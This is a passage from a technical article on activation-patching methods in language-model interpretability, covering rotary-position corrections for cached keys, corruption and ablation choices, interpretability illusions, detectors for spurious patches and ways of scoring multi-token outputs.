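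A cached key is different, because software usually stores keys after rotating them. The key from position 40 has already turned by 400 degrees. Its angle to the query is now 280 degrees, and the pair contributes only 0.17 of its maximum. The angle is the one that a token 28 positions after the query would have, which causal masking never allows. To correct this, the experimenter rotates the key by the offset d between the new position and the old position p0:

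R(d)R(p0) = R(p0 + d)

Here d is −30, so the key turns back by 300 degrees and ends at 100 degrees, the correct angle. A real head has many pairs that turn at different speeds, and the formula is exact for all of them. Values need no correction because RoPE never rotates them.

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, ran into this difference when trying to change a model's coding style by subtracting one cached text from another and adding the result to the model's cache. Only 27 per cent of the outputs were syntactically valid programs when both keys and values were altered, compared with all of them when only the values were altered at the same strength.

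### Models that store position in the residual stream

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position and adds it to the word vector before the first layer. A state copied from position 40 to position 10 therefore still contains the vector for position 40, and attention heads in later layers compute their queries and keys from that state. Before the first layer, one could correct this by subtracting the old position vector and adding the new one. In later layers there is no exact correction, because earlier layers have already used the old position in nonlinear computations. Lengthening the shorter prompt with neutral text until the two positions have the same number is safer, although the added text becomes part of the context.

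*Curved Inference* (2025) notes that RoPE models add no position vector at the start. Their residual streams still acquire some information about position later. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) finds that states of the same token at different positions are identical at the input and grow more distinct with every layer. Position may not account for all of this difference, since a later occurrence also has more text before it.

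Ruscio and colleagues trace part of the effect to causal masking. The fifth token of a text divides its attention among five tokens, so with equal scores each gets a weight of 0.2. For the hundredth token, each weight would be 0.01. The attention output added to the residual stream can therefore depend on absolute position. In the most affected head of each model, absolute position explained 5 per cent of the variation in attention scores beyond what distance explained in Llama-3.2-1B, 11 per cent in Qwen-2.5-3B and 24 per cent in Mistral-7B. Averaged over heads, the effect was concentrated in the first five positions, fell to about a quarter of that level over the next seven, and was small after the first 25. Moving a state from position 300 to position 150 should therefore cause little error of this kind, but moving states from the first few tokens of a text is riskier.

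### Context remains after rotation

Rotation puts a key at the right distance from later queries, but it doesn't change the text from which the model computed the key. Engineers face the same problem when they process two passages separately and join the caches to save time. Pustovit tested this with Qwen3-8B on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage:

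| How the model processed the passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Together, in one pass | 84.0% |
| Separately, with both caches numbered from position 0 | 78.0% |
| One after the other, with the second continuing from the first one's cache | 84.5% |

Pustovit describes the last arrangement as having correct positions, but it also restores the context, because the second passage can attend to the first. This is effectively the single pass done in two stages, and the two results differ by one question. The loss of six points, or twelve questions, could come from wrong rotations, missing context, or both. Processing the second passage alone and then rotating its keys by the length of the first would separate the two causes.

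Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Kamera*, apply this rotation and study what it leaves out. If material B normally follows material A, the missing part is

Δ = KV(B | A) − KV(B | nothing)

which is the difference between B's cache entries computed after A and those computed alone. On questions about two-page documents, joining separately processed parts left accuracy at 0.57 for questions that need one fact. For questions that connect several facts, accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.28 to 0.15 in another. Position can't explain the loss, because Ma and colleagues reproduced it by keeping B at its normal position and only blocking its attention to A. Relative to the size of the entries, Δ grew from 0.08 in the lower layers to 0.49 in the upper ones.

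They found no such loss on two-step questions about ordinary text and attribute the effect to images and video, where much of the meaning depends on connections between parts. Wrong rotation is therefore the likelier cause of most of Pustovit's loss, though the models and questions differ.

In a patching experiment, the copied state contains information from the donor text and lacks the information it would have taken from the recipient text. For example, a state copied from the third step of a calculation may contain the results of the first two steps, even if the experimenter labels it with the word at that position.

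### Readable information and used information

Information in a state is readable if some computation can extract it. The model uses that information if, in the original run, computation at later layers or tokens extracts it and the output depends on it. Many-to-one patching mainly tests whether information is readable, because the experimenter puts the state somewhere it might never have reached in the original run.

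*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, examines how Llama works out which day falls a given number of days after another. Patching the token that names the starting day has no effect after layers 15 to 17, which suggests that layer 18 copies the day to the last token. The day is probably still readable from the residual stream at its own token in layer 25, but the model no longer uses it there. Copying that late state into the last position could still change the answer, because the patch would put the day where the model computes its output.

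### Reasoning states in a direct-answer prompt

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used many-to-one patching on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. In the donor run, the model reasoned step by step. The recipient prompt contained the same question but asked only for the final number. They copied the residual stream of one reasoning token into the last prompt token at the same layer and let the model write up to 400 tokens. They repeated this for every reasoning token, at every second layer and the last layer.

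Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.6 per cent of the 1,319 questions correctly with reasoning and 8.7 per cent without it. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5 per cent of the questions, and for 99.7 per cent with Qwen 2.5 7B. Because the model had answered many of these questions incorrectly when it wrote out its reasoning, Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that hidden states can contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written solution is wrong.

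The 99.5 per cent figure counts a question as recovered if at least one patch succeeds. In Llama, a 150-token solution allows about 2,500 patches. If each had an independent 1-in-500 chance of success, over 99 per cent of questions would still count as recovered. The patches are not independent, and their real success rates are much higher, between 18 and 33 per cent depending on the layer. Where the written reasoning had failed, the average was 12.6 per cent. But each patch also slightly changes how the model continues, as resampling would, so a model that usually solves such problems in writing will probably solve a difficult one at least once in 2,500 attempts.

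Most of the successful attempts do seem to involve new written reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted Llama's patched outputs by form:

| What the patched model wrote | Share with the right answer |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 51.8% |
| One short step | 36.6% |
| The final answer only | 10.8% |

The patched model did well when the patch made it explain, but when it followed the instruction to give only a number, it did little better than the unpatched model's 8.7 per cent. The recipient prompt still contains the question, so the copied state need not contain any part of the solution.

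Their sample outputs show how a patch could start an explanation. Five of the ten open with the word that labels the copied state, such as "find" in "find the number of pears George has". All five come from patches at layer 13 or above, and none of the patches at layer 11 or below has this effect. One of the five was a patch after Llama's last layer, where the copied vector can only determine the first new token. That token was the labelled word, so the label seems to be the word a state produces rather than the word at which the model computed it. In Qwen, the last layer had the highest success rate of all, 35.3 per cent. At that layer, typing the same first word into an unpatched run would have the same effect.

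Patching at the last prompt token makes this more likely, because a prediction of the next word affects the output most directly there. Mehrafarin and colleagues used that token throughout, after a trial on 64 questions in which patches there moved the model furthest from its original answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues avoided the problem in their feature transfers by leaving the last token unpatched.

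Patches from donor tokens in the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 22.0 per cent for the last quarter, although the model has usually done more of the calculation by then. Some results suggest that late states contain the answer. When the patched model gave only a number, it was right 15.3 per cent of the time with states from the last quarter and 8 to 9 per cent with states from the other quarters. States from the last quarter also recovered the most questions when fewer than 25 new tokens were allowed, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of token and layer.

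Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance would do. On 100 questions, they took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced each copied vector h with

‖h‖ (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

Here ĥ is the original direction, û is a random direction at right angles to it, and α sets how much of the original remains. The vector's length stays the same. At α = 1 the patch is unchanged, so the success rate is 100 per cent. The rate fell to 82.5 per cent at α = 0.75, 67.0 at 0.5, 33.3 at 0.25 and 20.7 at 0, where the direction is fully random.

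So the direction of the copied state matters. But a random direction destroys both the prediction of "find" and any information about pears, so the test doesn't show which loss lowered the success rate. The 20.7 per cent figure is also not the general success rate of random vectors, because the sample contains only patches that had worked. This favours easy questions, including those the model answers correctly with no patch.

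A better control would copy the state for "find" from the solution to a different problem. If it worked as well, the original state probably contributed a way to begin an explanation. If it worked much worse, that would be good evidence that the original state contains information about the particular problem.

Even then, the experiment would not show that the reasoning run used the state, because the experimenters changed nothing in that run. If the run ended in a wrong answer, it evidently did not use the state to reach the right one. Even if it ended in the right answer, it may have done so without using the state.

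### Head outputs averaged by part of speech

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* includes the control with a different problem. It tests Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short problems from SVAMP, another arithmetic benchmark. Both prompts contain one worked example and lead the model to write "The answer is". Each patch copies the output of one attention head at one reasoning token into the direct run, at the position where the answer begins.

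Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect. The experimenters therefore averaged each head's scores over all tokens with the same part of speech, such as nouns or numbers, and chose the three best heads for each category. If a head qualified in several categories, they kept it only in the one where it scored best. They then patched all the chosen heads together.

Averaging hides where in the reasoning an effect arises. In "5 + 3 = 8", suppose the state at "8" scores 0.6 and the states at "5" and "3" score 0. The average for numbers is 0.2, although only the state at "8" has an effect.

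One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities of the patched run and those of the reasoning run. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and at most 0.693. The other is the correct token's logit minus that of its strongest competitor, rescaled using the two unpatched runs.

| Source of the copied outputs | Divergence from the reasoning run | Share of the logit margin recovered |
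|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.3865 | 0 |
| Reasoning about the same problem | 0.2415 | 0.178 |
| Reasoning about another problem | 0.2594 | 0.096 |

Reasoning about another problem produced 88 per cent of the fall in divergence and 54 per cent of the recovered margin, so most of the movement towards the reasoning run's probabilities does not depend on information about the specific problem. It could reflect a general tendency to produce a certain kind of number. The additional margin recovered with the right problem is better evidence of problem-specific content, but it is small and, with 32 problems, uncertain.

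Random vectors did not reproduce the improvement. The comparison somewhat favours the real states, because for each head the experimenters could choose among several parts of speech but drew only one random vector. They also selected the heads on the same problem they used to measure the joint effect, which probably inflates the scores.

The experimenters set these heads' outputs to zero while the model reasoned, to test whether it needs them. Zeroing the heads chosen by divergence reduced accuracy from 65.6 per cent to 0, and zeroing randomly chosen heads reduced it to 37.5 per cent. But zeroing heads chosen for their response to random vectors reduced it to 12.5 per cent, so part of the damage may come from choosing sensitive heads. In some of the affected runs, the model also left out the phrase "The answer is" or mixed in numbers from the worked example.

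This ablation is evidence that the model uses the heads when it writes a solution, but not that the answer depends on what a given head produced at "friends" or "5". The ablation removes the heads' outputs throughout the reasoning, while the patch takes an output from one token and inserts it directly where the answer begins. In the original run, that output could influence the answer only if later tokens attended to it or if it changed the words that followed.

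To test whether the model uses a hidden state, the experimenter has to intervene in the reasoning run itself. They can keep the written text fixed, replace the state at its original position with one from another problem, and check whether the answer changes. In the weekday task, this kind of test correctly finds no effect at the starting day's token in layer 25. That result applies only to layer 25, because the last token had already copied the day from a lower layer.

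## Choosing the corrupted run and the replacement value

An experimenter can replace a reasoning state with a state from another problem, a state from a paraphrase of the same problem, an average of states over many problems, or a vector of zeros. A patching score compares the original state with its replacement, so its meaning depends on both.

Replacing the state at the last word of "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the state from "The Colosseum is in" tests how much the answer depends on which landmark is in the prompt. A state from "The bakery is in" also removes the information that the prompt is about a famous building, and zeros remove even the information that a place should come next. All three patches could stop the model from writing "Paris", but only the Colosseum patch would show that the state distinguishes one landmark from another.

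### Noise or a different word

Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with random noise three times as large as the normal spread of word vectors, so the result doesn't correspond to any word. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this method with word swaps on several tasks.

For factual statements, Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they swapped the subject. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the swap peak. The evidence that middle layers store facts therefore depends partly on the type of corruption. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are wrong. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

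An experiment with GPT-2 small suggests why the methods differ. The correct next word after the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" is "Mary". In the upper layers, the name mover heads attend to one of the names and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. If the experimenter changes the second "John" to "Mary", the correct answer becomes "John", and the heads attend to John in the same way. If the experimenter adds noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on Mary and 0.21 on John. The noise removes the information about which name occurs twice, but it also disrupts the heads that would use this information.

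This changes what a patch can restore. The S-inhibition heads in the middle layers steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Restoring these heads' clean values brought back the whole logit difference after a word swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so an experimenter who used noise would underestimate them. Noise also gave one head in the lowest layer a negative score, although that head helps by detecting the repeated name.

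Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever a suitable pair exists, but the choice of word affects which components patching finds. Changing the second "John" alters which name occurs twice, and patching single heads then misses most of the name movers. Changing the two names in the first half of the sentence reveals all three name movers with almost every method, because it alters the names that these heads copy. Trying several swaps takes little compute and can reveal components that a single pair misses.

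### Replacing a component's output

A corrupted prompt changes many states at once. An ablation leaves the prompt unchanged and replaces one component's value with one that should contain no information about the prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways this replacement can damage the output. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing adds false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or has to process a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion shows how important the component is.

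Suppose an attention head outputs a single number, 9 after a man's name and 11 after a woman's, and the two kinds of name are equally common. The current prompt has a man's name. The table shows what each method would insert, along with two results from Li and Janson for the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary.

| Ablation | Value in place of 9 | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
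|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 10 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample (the value on a random prompt) | 9 or 11 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual (the value on a matched prompt) | 11 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | the constant that does least damage | 100% | 0.907 |

Zero is far from any value the head writes. Using it removes the difference between 9 and 11, but also the 10 or so that later layers receive on every prompt. Using the mean of 10 keeps this constant part, although the head never writes 10 either. Resampling always inserts a natural value, but half the time it is the value for the wrong gender. Counterfactual ablation deliberately inserts the wrong-gender value and keeps everything else about the prompt the same, so it comes closest to the word swap above.

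Optimal ablation searches for the constant that disturbs the output least:

a\* = the value of a that minimizes E[ L( M(X; a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output on prompt X, M(X; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures the difference between the two outputs, and E averages over the prompts of the task. Li and Janson start with the mean as the constant and improve it by gradient descent. The result can differ from the mean, for instance if later layers are more sensitive to low values than to high ones.

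No method that chooses its replacement value independently of the prompt can do less damage than the least damaging constant. The method's damage is the average over the one or more constants it inserts, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. Since neither the method nor the least damaging constant gives later layers any information about the prompt, any extra damage the method does comes from spoofing. By this measure, spoofing accounted for almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation for the median component.

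The choice of replacement value can also determine whether an explanation looks good. Li and Janson kept 1,000 connections of GPT-2 small and ablated the rest. The best circuit under optimal ablation had 32 per cent less loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62 per cent less than under mean ablation and 88 per cent less than under resampling. They also examined a circuit that researchers had found by hand for the same task. Under the older methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 per cent less loss, which made the manual circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less loss than the manual one.

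Replacing noise with an optimized constant also sharpened the results for factual statements. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability with the constant, whereas the peak with noise was 20.2 per cent. In layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise.

Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing completely, because any value of a component may convey something to later layers. The constant also depends on the prompts used to fit it. If nine out of ten prompts have the answer "Paris", the best constant may favour "Paris", and the component will then look less important than it would on a balanced set.

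A constant is useful for generated text because it needs no partner position. But the comparisons above concern one-token answers, and a constant that suits the last word before an answer may be misleading at a comma. The mean has the same problem, because an average over the tenth generated token of many answers mixes names, verbs and full stops. Averaging over tokens with a similar role would be better, but this requires the kind of labelling that Haklay and colleagues used for prompts.

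### Which text the corrupted run processes

The state at a generated token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written since. The model writes different text when the prompt is corrupted, so the experimenter has to choose which text to use when computing the corrupted states.

In the landmark example, the clean run continues "Paris. It opened in 1889" and the corrupted run "Rome. Work on it began". Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether the state at "in", the fifth new token, helps to determine the date, and plans to replace it with a corrupted state. There are at least four possible donor runs:

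| Text that the donor run processes | Fifth new token | Difference from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text: "The Colosseum is in Paris. It opened in" | in | The landmark, which now conflicts with the city |
| Own text: "The Colosseum is in Rome. Work on it" | it | The landmark, the city, the latest word and the kind of word that comes next |
| Padding: "The Eiffel Tower is in" and five blank tokens | blank | All the generated text |
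| Edited text: "The Colosseum is in Rome. It opened in" | in | The landmark and the city |

With the clean text, the positions stay aligned and every difference between donor and recipient comes from the prompt. However, the donor run still processes "Paris" and "It opened in", so its state may contain a good deal of information about the Eiffel Tower, especially as models often recover from corrupted input. The state could therefore be important even if the patch has little effect. Conversely, a large effect could be spoofing, because a model would rarely write on its own that the Colosseum is in Paris, and the donor state may partly reflect that contradiction.

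The corrupted run's own text contains no such contradiction, because the model wrote it. But the state at "it" comes before a verb and the state at "in" comes before a date, so this option brings back the problem of mismatched positions.

Experimenters can use padding when there is no natural corrupted prompt, as with an open-ended request that has no single right answer. Sun proposed one such method, called clean-to-clean patching. The experimenter samples a response from the model, pads the prompt with blank tokens to the length of the response, runs the model on the padded prompt and saves the states. These states then replace the corresponding ones in a run on the response. Sun describes the baseline as a model that has not generated anything.

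This comparison is very broad. In the example, the patch would remove both the context of the date and the information that the text is an English sentence, so a component that handles grammar could score as high as one that recalls dates. A long row of blanks is also unusual input and may produce unusual states.

Sun applied the method to questions about sports, such as whether a soccer player could have scored a touchdown, in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The method gave each connection in the model an importance score. The ranking of the connections was more consistent across random fifths of the dataset when the models reasoned in writing than when they answered directly. Sun takes this as preliminary evidence that written reasoning makes the model's computation more stable. The length of the responses could also explain the result. The patch removes more ordinary text from a longer response,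 and components that process ordinary text should rank high in every fifth.

The edited text extends the word swap from the prompt to the continuation. It changes only the parts of the sentence that depend on the landmark, so it is the closest equivalent of the classic experiment. However, someone has to write it, check its length, and check that the model assigns it reasonably high probability. This is feasible for short factual answers. In a long argument, a different premise may change every later step, and no edited version will match the original token by token. Li and Janson point out that even with short prompts, suitable pairs can be hard or impossible to construct for some tasks.

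Comparing the results from two of these texts can help explain an effect. Suppose the patch lowers the probability of "1889" with the edited text but not with the clean text. Only the edited text changes the city, so the state at "in" probably depends more on the written word "Paris" than on the landmark in the prompt.

If the patched run generates freely, the experimenter doesn't know its text in advance. One solution is to run the corrupted prompt in parallel, appending each token that the patched run generates. This is the same as the clean-text option except that the text grows during the experiment, and it has the same weaknesses.

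### Paraphrases as a placebo

Even a careful edit changes more than the experimenter intends, because it also changes the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how much this affects a model's answers, without patching. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1 per cent. The difference is not significant, so the first figure alone does not show gender bias.

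They therefore use paraphrases as a control. A language model rewrites each prompt to keep its meaning while changing about the same share of tokens as the edit under study, since larger edits can be expected to have larger effects. The edit counts as influential only if its effect exceeds that of the paraphrase. When Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at an uncorrected threshold of 5 per cent. The method can still detect real effects, such as the clear gender bias it found when models had to infer people's occupations from short biographies.

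The same control would work for patching. The experimenter could copy states from the paraphrase "The Eiffel Tower stands in" into the clean run, at the same places as the Colosseum states. If the Colosseum patch lowered the log-probability of the clean continuation by 3.0 and the paraphrase patch lowered it by 2.4, most of the damage would seem to come from inserting a state from any other run, and the evidence about landmarks would be much weaker than the 3.0 drop alone suggests.

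Subtracting one score from the other gives only a rough estimate, because patching scores include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the prompts' states. The placebo states should therefore be about as far from the clean states as the corrupted states are. Changing the same number of words doesn't guarantee this, but the experimenter can measure the distance directly.

A placebo is particularly useful for long outputs, where a patch can change the wording without changing the content. If the paraphrase patch turns "It opened in 1889" into "Opened in 1889, it", an exact-match score will fall even though the date is still right.

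### States the model would not produce

Some replacement states could not come from any text. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a state divergent if it lies outside the range of states the model produces on natural inputs. They give a geometric argument that patching part of a vector will eventually create such states.

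Suppose a state consists of two numbers and the natural states of some class fill a disc with radius r. One state lies at the right edge, at (r, 0) from the centre, and another at the top, at (0, r). The experimenter combines the first number of the right-edge state with the second number of the top state. The result, (r, r), is about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Among shapes without dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem, because in such a box every value of one number can occur with every value of the others.

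Replacing a whole residual-stream vector avoids the problem at a single position, since the model computed that vector. But the problem can still arise across positions. In any natural run, the states at "Tower" and "in" come from the same prompt, so patching only one of them creates a pair that may never occur otherwise.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three patching methods move language models' states from natural ones. The first adds the average difference between two classes of states. The second replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents states as sums of a few features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to learn which directions of a state to patch. With all three methods, the patched states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other.

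Divergence does no harm if later layers ignore the directions in which the state is unusual. The danger is that it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small example. A state has four numbers, h1 to h4, which feed into three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and a positive total means class A. The input of the third unit is

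h1 + h2 − h3 − h4

The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit's inputs for these four states are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so it is never active. The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first state of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit's input is then 0.5, which activates it, while the two units that normally detect class A remain at zero. The patch changes the class from B to A as intended, but entirely through the third unit, which plays no part in classifying the natural states.

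A divergent state may also affect the output only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the patched network outputs class A when a further input is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the patch, that input would have to reach 1 to produce class C. Each new token changes the context during generation, so a patch could produce the expected first word and still disrupt the text several words later.

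### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a patch can seem to locate a feature in a part of the model that doesn't use it. The problem arises in subspace patching, where the experimenter changes the state only along a chosen direction. For a direction v of length 1, a donor state a and a recipient state b, the patched state is

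b + (a·v − b·v) v

In an invented example, a model's state is (x, x, 0), where x is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The output is the first number plus twice the third, and its sign determines the answer. The output therefore depends on the first number but not the second. The third number is always zero, but changing it would change the output.

The experimenter patches from the Rome run into the Paris run along the direction that combines the second and third numbers equally. The state changes from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1), and the output changes from 1 to −1. The first number, which the model actually uses, still has its value for Paris, but the model answers "Rome", so the patch appears to have found where the model stores the city. The patch changes the answer because the second number differs between the runs and the third affects the output. Makelov and colleagues would call the second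 number causally disconnected and the third dormant.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small with the sentences about John and Mary. Donor and recipient differed only in the order of the two names, and they used DAS to search the layer 8 MLP for a direction that encodes this order. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one by 46.7 per cent, but changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Patching the MLP's full activation increased the logit difference by 8 per cent. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, patching along it reduced the logit difference by only 13.5 per cent.

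The invented example has the same property. Replacing the second and third numbers gives (1, −1, 0), and the output stays at 1. If one direction has a much larger effect than the whole component that contains it, a dormant pathway may be responsible. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that passed their checks. Patching it changed the predicted name in 74.8 per cent of cases, and most of the effect remained when they removed the direction's disconnected part.

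Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions. The invented example shows how this can happen. The first number is the one that the model uses, yet its direction is also the sum of a disconnected and a dormant direction:

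(3, 0, 0) = (2, 1, −1) + (1, −1, 1)

Moving the state along (2, 1, −1) leaves the output unchanged, since 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Natural states do not vary along (1, −1, 1), since x − x + 0 is zero for both cities, but moving the state along that direction would change the output. Patching the correct number therefore also meets the definition of an illusion.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the cases found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues partly agree. They write that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset, and they do not reject subspace patching in general. Being able to split a direction into two such parts is therefore weak evidence of an illusion. The comparison with the full component is more informative, as is checking that later heads respond as they do in natural runs.

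### Testing detectors with planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches work through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behave as before, but a patch can activate them. In one task, the models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in another they chose between "he" and "she". For each successful patch, Liu and Chen switched off the hidden pathways and checked whether the patch still worked.

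Liu and Chen then tested whether various detectors could identify the false successes. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural state scored only 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, so the false successes tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. They suggest that a planted shortcut lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one. Checking that a patched state lies close to natural states is therefore not enough to guard against false successes.

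The paper's own detector repeats the patched run while keeping every MLP neuron in the later layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the answer's logit difference disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that also corrects unusual combinations did better in some cases, but no version was reliable.

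Methods that search for a direction are especially vulnerable. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. Gradient descent finds whichever direction changes the output most easily, so a high success rate is not evidence that the direction is part of the model's own mechanism.

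In unmodified models, the detector flagged none of the successful full-state patches and at most 0.8 per cent of those made with other standard methods. It flagged more when DAS was barred from using the most obvious directions. Under that restriction, about 30 per cent of the successes on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen2.5-7B depended on neurons outside their normal range.

The low figures for standard methods are reassuring only about pathways the detector can detect. At the same threshold, it caught 80 to 94 per cent of false successes when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6 per cent when only their combination was unusual. It also restricts neurons only at the prompt's last position and tests a one-word choice. If a patch altered the cached keys and values and this changed the answer ten tokens later, the detector would miss it.

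## Scoring a patch on an output of many tokens

After choosing the positions and the replacement value, the experimenter still has to score the change in the output. For a one-word answer, the logit difference is enough. For a paragraph, the three common options are to score a single token that stands for the behaviour, to score the probability of a whole text fixed in advance, or to judge the text that the patched model generates freely. The same patch can look strong by one of these scores and weak by another.

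### One token as a proxy

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) study what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation such as "[1]" to an answer. They give the model each question twice, once with a document that contains the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then patch between the two runs at the point where the answer is complete, as in "The capital of Uganda is Kampala". Their score is the logit of "[" minus the logit of the full stop, rescaled using the two unpatched runs. Computing this score takes one forward pass per patch and no generation.

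This score takes little compute. By this measure, corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60 per cent of the preference for a citation, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10 to 30 per cent.

However, the score covers only two tokens. As van Dort and Heuss point out, it can't always separate a component that promotes citations from one that keeps the sentence from ending. It also misses citations written without brackets. When they let the model answer questions about several documents, it sometimes wrote "from Document 1" instead. A patch that caused this change of wording would look like a loss of citation. The score also doesn't measure whether the number inside the brackets will be right.

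A two-token score can also show a preference when the model is unlikely to write either token. Suppose a patch leaves "[" with a probability of 0.02 and the full stop with 0.01. The logit difference favours a citation two to one, but 97 per cent of the probability is on other tokens. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, guards against this by counting a patch as changing the answer from one label to the other only if the two labels together have a probability of at least 0.30.

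A proxy works best when the chosen token determines most of what follows. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, study solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one case, this error led Qwen-2.5-72B to give a determinant as 323 instead of 83. They replay the model's solution up to the sign and compare the logits of plus and minus. The rest of the calculation depends on the sign, so this comparison covers much more of the output than comparing a bracket with a full stop.

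An experimenter can check a proxy without patching by forcing each of the two tokens and letting the model continue. If the model often cites a source in the next sentence after a forced full stop, the bracket is a poor measure of whether it cites.

### The probability of a complete answer

Many pairs of answers differ only after the first token. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) ask two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, to read the exact value of a bar in a chart. They then change the chart, for example by making the bar one tick taller or shorter, and copy states from the original chart's run into the run on the changed chart. If the right answer changes from 45 to 40 and the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, both answers begin with "4", so a score for the first token would not show whether the patch restored the original answer.

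They therefore score the complete answer by teacher forcing. For an answer a with tokens a₁ to a_T, the score is

S(a) = Σ log P(aₜ | chart, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

This is the log-probability of the whole answer. Let a_o be the right answer for the original chart and a_c the right answer for the changed one. The margin in any run is

M = S(a_o) − S(a_c)

and the restoration ratio rescales the patched margin by the two unpatched runs, as for a single token:

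R = (M_patched − M_changed) / (M_original − M_changed)

In an invented example, "4" has a log-probability of −0.1 in every run, and only the second digit varies:

| Run | S("45") | S("40") | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chart | −0.2 | −3.2 | 3.0 |
| Changed chart | −3.2 | −0.2 | −3.0 |
| Patched | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |

The ratio is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. Niu and colleagues used this measure to compare regions of the same chart. Patching the image tokens around the top of the bar, where the two charts differ, gave an average R of 0.78 in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL. Patching the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49.

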